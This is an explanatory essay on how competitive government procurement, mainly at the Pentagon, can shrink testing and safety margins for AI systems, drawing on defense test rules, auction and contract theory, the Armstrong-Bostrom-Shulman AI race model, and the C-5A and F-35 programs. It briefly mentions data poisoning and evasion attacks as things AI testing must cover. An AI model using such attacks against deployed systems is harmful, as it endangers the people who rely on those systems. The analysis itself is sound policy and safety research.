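# How Competitive Government Procurement Affects Safety Margins in Advanced AI

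## How governments buy and test AI systems

Public bodies buy goods and services from outside suppliers through procurement, which is usually competitive. The buyer publishes what it wants, companies bid, and one or more of them win the work. Armed forces and civilian agencies get much of their advanced AI this way because private firms build most of the leading models. Competition tends to attract more suppliers and lower prices. It also gives bidders a reason to deliver early and charge little, and a buyer in a hurry may accept less proof that a system works. How much these pressures weaken testing and safety requirements, and under what conditions, is disputed. Most of the evidence is American because the United States publishes more about its military purchasing than other countries do. That evidence mainly concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration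 has called the Department of War since September 2025.

Three kinds of arrangement recur in the evidence. In a single-winner contract, the buyer narrows the field to one supplier, a step called a "down-select". That supplier gets the production work, and its rivals get nothing further. A prize pays a set reward to whoever does best at a stated task, often in a live demonstration. Fast pathways let officials skip parts of ordinary contracting or review. One is the other transaction agreement, which Liang (2025) explains in *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* is legally not a contract and is exempt from some federal purchasing rules. Another is the middle tier of acquisition, which is for prototyping or fielding a system within about five years. A single purchase can combine these arrangements.

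Long delivery times make speed appealing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for the 82 programs in GAO's 2019 count. The auditors think the delays come from optimistic initial plans, which testing exposes, although program offices often blame the problems that surface in testing.

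### From requirement to fielding

Suppose the US Army wants software that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video. It first needs a document stating what share of vehicles the software must find, in what weather, and with how many false alarms. Until recently, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers from across the services, validated such documents under the JCIDS process. The Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* told the council to stop, as far as the law allows, and left the Army and the other services to set their own requirements. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, dates the successor process to January 2026.

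A program manager, who runs the purchase day to day, then proposes a route, and a more senior official called the milestone decision authority approves it. GAO lists four routes that matter for weapons testing: major capability acquisition, the middle tier, a software pathway and one for urgent needs.

The buyer then issues a solicitation, the document that invites bids, and testing already matters at this stage. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, testers work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the training data, the trained model and the developer's training methods. If the buyer leaves those terms out, it has to negotiate for them after the vendor has won the contract.

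A contracting officer awards the contract, usually after officials have compared the bids on price, technical merit and past performance. The last criterion favours established firms. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to issue guidance on other kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and tests of the technology, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Officials may therefore have some test results before the award.

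Contractor and government engineers conduct developmental testing while the design can still change, to find faults and check the system against its technical specifications. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the test strategy for programs in the top oversight category and advises on others. Methods for testing AI are unsettled. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become hard for many AI components and that the tools are still emerging. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) contains the office's advice on methods, which programs are generally free to disregard.

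In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its purpose. Each military service has its own agency to run these tests. For major programs, an office independent of the services, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), must approve the test plan beforehand and report on the results.

The Department of Defense manual divides the data into four sets. The developer trains the software on one, tunes it on another, and shares a third with the government for testing. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It has no items in common with the other sets and includes "out-of-distribution" samples, meaning examples unlike the training data. For the Army, these might be vehicles under snow or in a camouflage pattern new to the model. Live-fire testing is separate and normally shows how a system survives attack. For AI, it must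 include data poisoning (corrupting the data the model learns from) and evasion (inputs designed to fool the model).

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning from all of this AI-specific procedure until test methods mature. That exclusion includes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They are still subject to operational testing under the parent rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers Pentagon systems in general. But the manual gives their testers no equivalent AI procedure.

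Software also needs an authorization to operate, which is a security official's decision that it may run on a given network. The wait is usually three to six months or longer, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). An Army authorization for the office network does not cover equipment in the field, so the drone software might need two authorizations. The decision authority then approves release, and commanders start using the software.

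An AI system will rarely stay the same after testing, because developers retrain models and vendors replace them. Under the Department of Defense manual, the program manager must write down what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must help detect data drift, a gradual change in the inputs that can make a model unreliable, and must support reverting to an earlier version. Models are likely to change more often, as the Department of War (2026), in its January AI strategy, wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

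### Measuring a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap between the reliability that testers have demonstrated under hard conditions and the minimum that the system's use requires. The software may be more reliable than its tests have shown, but a buyer cannot count on reliability that nobody has measured.

Measuring it is harder than it looks when nothing goes wrong. Let *p* be the true chance of failure on any one trial. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

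(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. Surgeons face the same problem as weapons buyers, since a new technique may have had no complications so far only because few patients have had it.

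A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 clean trials, or roughly 4,700 trials if one of them fails. If the Army can tolerate one missed vehicle in 100, it requires 99% reliability. Software with a perfect record over 100 trials has a demonstrated reliability of about 97%, so its margin is negative by about two percentage points. After 1,000 clean trials, its demonstrated reliability is 99.7% and the margin is positive.

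Some statisticians think the bound is the wrong thing to report. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who use it to be cautious can make mistakes when they base later decisions on it. They prefer to combine the trials with other evidence, such as results from similar systems, and state their assumptions openly. This is reasonable for AI and can reduce the number of trials a buyer needs. But it also lets an eager buyer choose assumptions that give the answer they want, which they cannot do with the plain bound.

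The formula also holds only under conditions that AI tests easily violate. Trials must be independent, and a thousand frames from one drone flight are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Trials must also resemble real use, including its difficult parts. Clear-weather trials, however many, provide no evidence of how a system performs in fog. Finally, testers must count the right failures. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a component or system may not reflect how it performs in operation. For example, software that labels single frames well could still lose track of a vehicle each time the vehicle passes behind a tree.

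Changing a model weakens earlier test results because those trials measured the old version. Retraining can fix one weakness and introduce another, and two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero, but in practice evaluators carry over some confidence from the old results. The approach of Winkler and colleagues is useful here because it requires evaluators to state how much those results should count. If they counted for nothing, a buyer who took a new model every month and needed a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would need nearly 3,000 failure-free trials a month. A computer could perhaps run that many overnight for software that labels stored video, once people had labelled enough new footage, but flying a drone that many times a month is probably impractical.

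A new setting has the same effect even if the model stays fixed. Courtney gives the example of a Navy model trained on sonar data, which is no use to the Army without its own data. He finds that each service sets its own threshold for sufficient evidence, so one service's approval carries no formal weight with another. He treats the resulting repeat testing mainly as waste, which is reasonable where two services want the same thing for nearly the same job. But some of the repetition produces new information, because the second service works in conditions the first never tested.

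### Which requirements the Pentagon can waive

Whether officials may drop a test depends more on who ordered it than on how important it is. Congress sets statutory requirements, and officials may waive them only if a statute allows it, a rule that DAU's *Tailoring Guidance* repeats for program managers. The Pentagon sets non-statutory requirements itself and can waive them. Much of its internal documentation is not required by default. Instead, the program manager "tailors in" the items that suit the program, and the decision authority approves the selection.

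The main statutory protection is in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. A major weapons program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batch, until it has completed operational testing and DOT&E has reported to the Secretary and Congress. Computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing, and the contractor's employees may not help conduct the tests except in roles they would also fill in combat.

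These are strong rules with a narrow reach. Congress defines major programs largely by cost, and the Army's drone software would probably fall below the line. The rules also govern production, a step that means a good deal for aircraft and very little for software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. The duties written specifically for AI mostly sit lower down:

| Duty | Source | Who can lift it |
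|---|---|---|
| Complete operational testing before full production of a major weapon | U.S. Code | Congress |
| Get DOT&E's approval for a major program's operational test plan | U.S. Code | Congress |
| Keep a test dataset from the AI developer | Department of Defense manual | The Pentagon |
| Set triggers for new tests after fielding | Department of Defense manual | The Pentagon |
| Follow recommended methods for developmental testing of AI | Department of Defense guidebook | Optional already |

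The manual allows exceptions, which DOT&E must approve for programs on its oversight list. In January 2026, the Department of War also created a board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements that slow AI down. Congress can change the statutory requirements too. Briefing Papers counts 75 sections of law that Congress repealed or amended through a single provision of the fiscal 2026 act, though the stated targets were mostly reporting mandates, expired pilot programs and outdated rules.

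### Three ways a margin can shrink

Competition or haste can affect the required standard, the testing done against it, or the buyer's willingness to act on a bad result. Evidence of each effect appears in a different place. Someone who counted only test hours, for example, would miss a requirement that officials had relaxed before testing began.

If the Army requires a failure rate below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the number of trials the software must complete without a failure falls from 2,995 to 299, and it may pass comfortably. This does not make its users safer, because a written requirement is an official's estimate of what the job demands, and the job has not changed. There can be good reasons to relax a requirement, for instance if the first draft was stricter than any user needed, so a relaxed requirement does not prove that a safety margin has been lost.

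An agency can weaken testing without changing the requirement. The Army might still require a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 but stop after 300 trials without a failure, which support a claim of only about 1 in 100. Or it might run all 2,995 trials, but only in good weather, on data the developer has already seen, or on last year's model. These shortcuts are harder to spot than a short test because the number of trials looks right.

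Finally, the buyer can set a demanding standard, test thoroughly, learn that the system falls short, and field it anyway. Title 10 allows this. DOT&E must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat, but the Secretary may attach comments and proceed to production even if that opinion is unfavourable. If the Pentagon decides to field a major system before the final production decision, DOT&E's report is due only "as soon as practicable" afterwards. A commander facing an urgent threat may reasonably prefer a flawed system to none. According to GAO's account of programs that began with unrealistic plans, bad news more often leads to higher costs, delays and reduced capability. Reducing capability can lower the required standard after the system has failed the test.

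## Why competing bidders may spend less on safety

A company preparing a bid has a limited number of engineers and a deadline. An engineer who spends a week looking for conditions in which the software fails cannot spend that week improving the version that officials will see demonstrated. If the demonstration affects who wins the contract and the testing does not, competition gives the company a reason to put the engineer on the demonstration. That incentive is stronger when the contract is worth more, when a better demonstration does more to improve the odds of winning, and when the company expects to pay less if the system fails later.

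### A contest between two firms

In an invented example, two equally good firms compete for a contract that will bring the winner $20 million in profit, so each has a 50% chance. Either can take a week from robustness testing, which checks how a system copes with unusual or hostile conditions, and spend it on demonstration work. If only one firm does this, its chance of winning rises to 55%. If it wins, the missed testing also adds one percentage point to the chance of a later failure that would cost the firm $50 million, so the average added cost is $0.5 million.

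One firm's expected profit then depends on both firms' choices:

| This firm | Rival keeps testing | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps testing | $10M | $9M |
| Cuts testing | $10.73M | $9.75M |

The $10.73 million is 55% of $19.5 million. Cutting pays better in both columns, so a firm that cares only about profit will cut regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Both firms therefore cut, and each has an expected profit of $9.75 million instead of the $10 million it would have if neither cut. Each firm's chance of winning is back at 50% because both did the extra demonstration work, and the buyer gets a less tested system whichever firm wins. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

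A large enough liability reverses the choice. Let *V* be the profit, *p* a firm's chance of winning when both cut, *d* the chance it gives up by testing alone, and *L* the expected liability from cutting. Testing earns (*p* − *d*)*V* and cutting earns *p*(*V* − *L*), so testing is better when

*L* > *dV*/*p* = 0.05 × $20M / 0.5 = $2M.

Testing is the better choice above $2 million, and cutting is better below about $1.82 million, whatever the rival does. Between those figures, each firm does best by copying the other, so two firms that expected each other to test would both test.

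The threshold, meaning the liability needed to keep a firm testing, rises in proportion to the contract's profit and reaches $20 million when that profit is $200 million. It is also higher for a weaker firm. If the odds are 80 to 20 and being the only firm to test lowers either firm's chance of winning by five percentage points, the threshold is $1.25 million for the favourite and $5 million for the underdog. The effect of more bidders depends on how much testing lowers a firm's chance of winning. With four equal firms, each starting at 25 percent, a five-point drop raises the threshold to $4 million. If a week of demonstration work matters less in the larger field and the drop is only two and a half points, the threshold stays at $2 million.

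Liability here means only what the firm itself pays. If the skipped week of testing would have prevented $5 million of expected harm to soldiers and the government, skipping it causes a net loss overall, but firms that bear only a tenth of the harm will still skip it. The example also assumes a single contest, a buyer who gives no credit for testing, and firms that cannot make a binding agreement to keep testing. The five-point gain is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If a week of demonstration work improved the odds by only one point, the threshold would fall to $0.4 million and both firms would keep testing.

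### What the buyer can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when a contract should not reward measurable work at all. In one case, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. The builder has limited effort to divide between the two. If the contract pays a bonus for punctuality, time spent on detail reduces the bonus, so the builder spends none on it. Under flat pay, the builder gains nothing by favouring either task and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract in the model therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

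A contest for a contract is an extreme version of the bonus, since the firm's whole profit can depend on the task the buyer can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, and they mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A developer who trained a model on the buyer's test data would be doing much the same thing, which is one reason for the Pentagon's testers to keep a dataset to themselves.

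The result needs strong assumptions. The two tasks must compete for the same effort, the unmeasured one must be essential, and the builder must be willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover the opposite case, in which doing one task makes the other easier and a stronger reward for the measured task helps both. In some AI work, such as stopping the software from losing track of vehicles behind trees, the same effort improves both the demonstration and the product, while tuning the software to the range where the demonstration will take place helps only the demonstration.

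Flat pay does not help when a contract is awarded, because the buyer has to choose between bidders on some basis, but it can help afterwards. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that Laffont and Tirole use concern for quality to explain why governments sometimes sign cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a supplier's costs and add a fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model also favours giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. By the same logic, the people who search for faults should not be the people whose bid depends on the demonstration.

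Much of the problem disappears if the buyer can measure robustness and write it into the contract. In 1993 the economist Yeon-Koo Che modelled auctions in which firms offer both a price and a level of quality, and the best combined score wins. Suppose the buyer treats each week of robustness testing as equivalent to a price cut of $0.7 million, and a firm's first week costs it $0.3 million, its second $0.6 million and its third $0.9 million. The firm will offer two weeks, because each of those costs less than the equivalent price cut and a third would cost more. Facing ten rivals instead of one would lower its price but not change the amount of testing it offers.

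Che's model assumes that the buyer can verify quality and hold the winner to it. A buyer can easily count weeks of testing, but it wants a system that works in fog, and a firm can run two weeks of tests too gentle to find anything. The model also assumes that one firm's costs are independent of another's. Branco, in *The design of multidimensional auctions*, allows for correlated costs and finds that the buyer then needs two stages, first choosing a firm and then bargaining with it over quality. AI developers' costs are probably correlated, since they buy similar chips and hire similar people. But a buyer that leaves testing to the second stage may have already dismissed the other bidders, and its bargaining position then depends on whether it can bring them back.

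Competition can also lower quality without any firm changing what it does, by selecting firms that were already careless. Manelli and Vincent analysed this in 1995, and *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) classifies their model as one of adverse selection, in which the bidders most eager to win are the ones the buyer should least want. Suppose a careful supplier can build a system for $10 million that is worth $18 million to the buyer, while a careless one can build a system for $7 million that is worth $9 million. The buyer cannot tell them apart. In an auction where the price falls until one of them drops out, the careful supplier leaves at $10 million, and the buyer pays the careless one that price for a system worth $9 million. Choosing a supplier at random and paying it $10 million would instead give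 the buyer an average gain of $3.5 million.

The auction fails in this example because care adds $9 million to the value but only $3 million to the cost. If care added less to the value than to the cost, the cheap supplier would be the right choice. The failure also requires that the buyer can neither observe quality before the award nor enforce it afterwards. Carril and colleagues describe a more recent design by Lopomo, Persico and Villa, the "lowball lottery auction", which sets a minimum price as well as a maximum to reduce cheap suppliers' advantage. In the example, a $10 million minimum would lead both suppliers to bid the same amount, which would produce the coin toss.

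### Races with more than two entrants

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same temptation for teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *μ* is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

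Consider first the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Reducing safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team wins one time in *n* and then runs the extra risk. The two balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Halving what a team loses when a rival wins has the same effect on safety as halving the number of teams.

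Better information increases the risk in many cases. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if everyone knows everyone's. In that last case, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. A public demonstration could increase the risk in the same way by showing bidders how close they are.

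When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risk, as the underdog does in the two-firm example. Adding competitors usually increases the danger, but here it can reduce the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when *μ* = 1, but lowers it from about 2.1% to 0.5% when *μ* = 6. Only weak teams cut precautions when *μ* = 6, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two.

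Some of this applies to government contracts. A firm that gets nothing when its rival wins has an enmity of 1, and a firm that can still expect a smaller share of the work has a lower one. But the winner in the model loses everything in a disaster, whereas a vendor whose product fails may keep most of what the government has already paid. In that respect, the model understates the temptation to cut safety. It also overstates that temptation because whoever finishes first wins, with no customer who can refuse an AI that has not passed a test. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each unit of safety always reduces a firm's competitive position by one unit. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing one contest with another, but not as forecasts for any real purchase.

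### What competition did to real contracts

Economists have studied the effects of competition on large numbers of government contracts, but they have usually measured cost, delay or innovation, which official records cover better than safety.

US agencies must generally use a central website to advertise contracts they expect to exceed $25,000. Carril and colleagues used this rule to compare Pentagon purchases just above $25,000 with similar ones just below it. Their data cover about 86,000 contracts of $10,000 to $40,000 from fiscal 2015 to 2019, nearly all of which went to the cheapest acceptable quote. Data-processing equipment and software was among the most common categories. They left out research and development, and the price range excludes major weapons.

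The share of contracts that agencies advertised rose from about 30% to 50% at the threshold. Advertising brought in roughly 60% more bids and lowered the award price by 6% on average. But in the part of the sample where the same firm could be compared across contracts, it raised the share of contracts with a cost overrun by 7.6 percentage points and the share with a delay by 5 points. The harm appeared in the quarter of purchases that were hardest to specify, such as medical services and facility operation. No harm was detected for simpler goods like fuel and lumber.

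Most of the harm came from a change in which firms won. When Carril and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, the effect of advertising shrank to 2.2 points for overruns and −1.3 points for delays, neither distinguishable from zero. In their model of the bidding, 77% of the extra overruns come from the type of firm that bids only when an agency advertises.

This fits Manelli and Vincent's explanation better than it fits the two-firm example, where the same firms put in less effort. But the same split may not hold for frontier models.

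The Pentagon already knows the few companies that build advanced AI systems, so advertising contracts more widely would attract few unknown bidders. Any harm would have to come mainly from changes in how those companies behave, and contracts lasting 54 days on average provide little evidence about such changes. Overruns are also a poor measure of danger, because a contract can run late when the buyer insists on more testing.

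In the study's model, officials who are free to decide whether to advertise give later overruns too little weight compared with the award price. The cheapest policy would be to advertise nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones, which would cut average costs by 2.4% compared with no advertising. The $25,000 rule cuts them by 0.9%. AI systems would presumably count as complex, since buyers find it hard to specify in advance everything the software should do.

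An Italian study of a similar rule found no such harm. According to Carril and colleagues, Coviello and Mariniello (2014) found that publicity brought more bids and lower prices without affecting delays. The Italian auctions already drew about 36 bidders, so three more made little difference, whereas the American contracts went from about 3.5 bids to nearly six. Italy also used average-bid auctions, which award the work to a bidder near the average and discard very low offers, including the most reckless bids and many good ones. *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2017) estimates that this format fails to select the lowest bidder about two-thirds of the time.

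Low prices can also be temporary. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis 2013) measures the effect of awarding public works to the lowest bidder, using the different dates at which Italian authorities adopted the practice. Renegotiation after the award erased at least half of the savings. Where authorities first checked that the lowest bid was credible, performance did not get worse, but the initial savings were a third smaller and awards took longer. An authority that appeared to save €1 million without checks therefore kept at most €500,000, while with checks it would have kept about €670,000 if the price held. These figures cover money and time, so they do not establish that the cheaper works were less safe. They do suggest that a winning bid is unreliable when the supplier expects to renegotiate it, and an AI vendor could renegotiate a testing commitment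 as easily as a price.

Contests for research money can turn out quite differently. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) studied an Air Force program that funds research by small firms. In the program's conventional contests, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open contests, in which firms could propose whatever they thought it might need. The study covered about 7,300 proposals from 2017 to 2019 and compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost.

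Winning an open contest increased military adoption by 11 percentage points, venture capital funding by 12 and patenting by 9, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the same researchers' summary of the version they published in 2025. Winning a conventional contest improved none of these and only made a firm more likely to win more awards from the same program. The gap remained large among 507 firms that had applied to both kinds of contest, so it did not arise only because open contests attracted better companies.

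These results are good evidence that a contest can produce useful technology when the buyer does not dictate the solution, but they are not evidence about safety. Evaluators scored proposals on technology, team and commercial potential, with no separate score for safety, and a technology counted as adopted if the firm later won other Pentagon contracts. Both kinds of award were competitive, so the comparison is about how tightly the buyer specifies its needs, not how hard firms compete.

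Howell and her co-authors think open awards work partly because they can lead to much larger contracts. Anduril, a defence start-up, won its first government contract through the program in 2019 and had more than $750 million in defence contracts by 2024. If a firm in the two-firm example had such prospects, *V* in the liability formula would include the later contracts as well as the first award, so a higher liability would be needed to keep the firm testing.

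### Reputation, repeat business and rivals

The prospect of later contracts can also make a firm more careful, because a failure could lose it that work. In the two-firm example, skipping a week of testing added one percentage point to the chance of a failure. Suppose a failure would also lose the firm all its future business with the buyer. That business would have to be worth $150 million in profit to raise the expected cost of skipping the testing by $1.5 million, to the $2 million threshold. A large established contractor might have that much at stake, but a start-up on its first bid has no record to lose. If the fault takes years to appear, the managers who skipped the testing may also have left by then.

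The best evidence on reputation comes from *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023), one of the few studies that measure safety directly. It examines a buyer that had awarded contracts on price alone and then began to count suppliers' past performance as well. Compliance with safety and quality standards rose from 25% of the items that auditors checked to 90%. The improvement lasted, extended to every supplier and cost the buyer almost nothing. An earlier version (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) identifies the buyer as a large Italian utility company and examines how suppliers responded to the announcement of the change.

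Because every supplier improved, the change cannot have come only from replacing bad firms with good ones. Suppliers apparently could have met the standards earlier but did not while price decided the award. This matches the behaviour in the two-firm example and supports it more strongly than anything in the American contract data. But the evidence comes from a single company, and from work that auditors could check against a list. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model can fail, so a vendor rated on the known ones might neglect the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder would.

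Repeat business can have a similar effect without a formal rating, if officials are free to return to suppliers who did well. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (2018), Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo warn that removing this freedom to prevent corruption can also prevent productive long-term relationships. Carril and colleagues cite the paper's finding that Italian buyers with more discretion chose the same winners more often, and that the prospect of repeat work disciplined suppliers. This discipline depends on the buyer's willingness to switch suppliers. Carril and colleagues also found that Pentagon buyers preferred incumbents for reasons unrelated to price or overruns. A supplier that expects to be rehired anyway has little reason to run an extra week of tests.

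Rivals are another check, since a losing bidder has the expertise to recognise a fault and a commercial reason to report it. *Competition in the Execution Phase of Public Procurement* (Racca, Cavallo Perin and Albano, 2011) discusses the role of losing bidders after the buyer has signed the contract. Even a small chance of exposure before the award could deter a firm from cutting its testing. In the two-firm example, a firm no longer profits from being the only one to cut once there is a 7% chance that its rival will find out and the buyer will disqualify it. The threat is weaker if both firms have cut, because a complaint may prompt questions about the complainant's own testing. Rivals also need access to the product to find faults. They can test the public version of a commercial model, but they will rarely see the version adapted for a military customer. Officials may also discount a rival's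 warnings because it wants the contract.

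## Winner-take-all contracts

A losing bidder can expose a rival's faults only while it employs people who understand the system. After a winner-take-all award, those people usually move to other work, and within a few years the buyer may have no other supplier. This matters most when a test goes badly, because the buyer can then only repair the system, wait, or use it as it is.

The problems start before the contract is awarded. One contract may cover decades of production, which makes the prize far larger than in the two-firm example and raises the liability needed to keep a firm testing. Bidders also have to estimate the cost and schedule of something nobody has built, so even if they are all honest, the winner is likely to be one of the more optimistic. Officials also have reasons to accept an optimistic bid. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Pentagon's budget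 process encourages them to award huge development contracts quickly, before the money goes to another program. Programs then pass early reviews based on paperwork and promises instead of demonstrated performance.

An optimistic schedule also means production may start while engineers are still testing the design. By the time tests reveal serious faults, the losing bidders may have broken up their teams. GAO found that programs under this kind of pressure have generally cut quantities and accepted deficient systems.

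### Why a buyer might field a faulty system

Suppose tests find a fault in a new drone, and officials expect it to cause $100 million of harm if they field the drone uncorrected. Correcting the design before production costs $20 million, so they correct it. But if the factory has already built 100 drones and each needs another $1 million of work, the total cost rises to $120 million, and fielding the faulty drones looks cheaper. The cause is the overlap between testing and production, which auditors call concurrency, and it can arise with any number of suppliers.

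Now suppose the factory has built nothing, but the supplier cannot correct the fault. A rival still under contract could take over for an extra $50 million, while a firm that disbanded its team two years ago would need $500 million to start again. The buyer would switch to a rival still under contract, but a single-winner contract leaves no such rival, so the buyer fields the faulty drone.

A sole supplier that can make the $20 million repair may charge nearly $100 million for it, because the buyer has no cheaper option. The buyer overpays but still gets the repair, so safety doesn't suffer unless the budget runs out first.

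### The C-5A transport

In 1965 the US Air Force tried to prevent this kind of overcharging through "total package procurement". Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed competed for one contract to develop the C-5A, a very large transport aircraft, and to build 115 of them. Under the usual practice, a firm could bid low for development and raise its price once it was the only possible manufacturer. The Air Force wanted to settle the development and production prices while it still had three bidders.

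Lockheed won with the lowest price, which proved far too low. In late 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost official, told Congress that the program could run about $2 billion over. The aircraft was also too heavy, and Lockheed took weight out of the wing to meet the contract's guarantees. Lockheed was in the same position as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, since the buyer could check weight immediately but the wing's durability only much later.

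The Air Force committed to a second production run in January 1969, and that July a wing cracked in a ground test before reaching its required strength. The Air Force kept the aircraft but restricted their loads and flying to preserve the wings, and it cut the order to 81. In the 1980s it put new wings on the 77 that remained, for about $1.5 billion.

Although overlap explains why so many aircraft needed new wings, the single award is the better explanation for why the fixed price did not hold. Officials feared that enforcing it would bankrupt Lockheed, so in 1971 they agreed to reimburse the company's costs and limited its loss to $200 million. A firm that expects such a rescue has less to fear from its mistakes, whatever liability its contract sets out.

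### The F-35 fighter

The F-35 stealth fighter program also had a single winner and began production before testing was finished. Lockheed Martin beat Boeing to the contract in October 2001, and the Pentagon planned from the start to develop, test and build the aircraft at the same time. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013) compares how many aircraft the United States bought each year with the share of developmental flight tests finished in time to inform the purchase. The figures from 2014 onwards were plans.

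| Fiscal year | Aircraft bought to date | Cost to date | Flight tests finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 28 | $7.1B | Under 1% |
| 2011 | 90 | $21.3B | 9% |
| 2012 | 121 | $27.6B | 22% |
| 2014 | 179 | $40.1B | 54% |
| 2016 | 289 | $57.8B | 91% |

The program office expected to spend about $900 million correcting faults in the 58 American aircraft from the first four contracts, or $15.5 million each. It forecast another $827 million for the next six contracts, or roughly $3.6 million per aircraft. The cost per aircraft was lower presumably because the factory could build in more of the corrections as testing went on. Under the fifth contract, Lockheed and the government agreed to split the cost of known changes equally.

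By this forecast, retrofits would add about 3% to the $57.8 billion purchase. The program office made the forecast with about two-thirds of the flight tests still to come, and testing then took longer than planned. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) counted 285 aircraft under contract, including 68 for other countries, when about 10% of the development program was unfinished. If the forecast was right, a defender of overlap could reasonably call the retrofits a fair price for having hundreds of aircraft sooner, but their cost does not show how much risk pilots ran in aircraft awaiting corrections.

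Title 10 is supposed to keep production low until operational testing is complete, but "low-rate" production of the F-35 grew until Lockheed was building at its full capacity of 156 aircraft a year. By GAO's count, the company had delivered more than 990 aircraft when the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. Defense One's *F-35 finally approved for full-rate production, years late* (2024) called the approval "more of a technicality". DOT&E's report on the tests was highly classified, and POGO, a watchdog group, questioned in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* whether Congress had the information it needed to challenge the decision.

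GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) traced most of the program's instability to simultaneous development, testing and production. In 2017 GAO also cited the decision to start without enough knowledge of the technology and design. Neither explanation depends on having a single supplier. The Pentagon reduced its planned purchases through 2017 from 1,591 aircraft to 365, which gave testers more time and did not require a second manufacturer.

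The armed services also made different decisions about the same aircraft from the same company. The Marine Corps declared its F-35s ready for initial use in 2015 and the Air Force followed in 2016, both with limited combat capability. The Navy planned to wait until 2018, after engineers had developed and tested the full capability.

Later events show the effect of having one supplier more clearly. Defense One (2025) reported that, after chronic delays and cost overruns, the Pentagon refused new F-35s for a year, then began accepting them again in July 2024 with limited software. Lockheed planned to begin delivering combat-capable aircraft with the upgraded hardware and software in 2026, three years late. The refusal put some pressure on the company, but the Pentagon had no other new stealth fighter to buy. GAO's 2026 review of waste also found that the program had paid contractors hundreds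 of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, and that contractors could earn part of the fee for aircraft delivered up to 60 days late.

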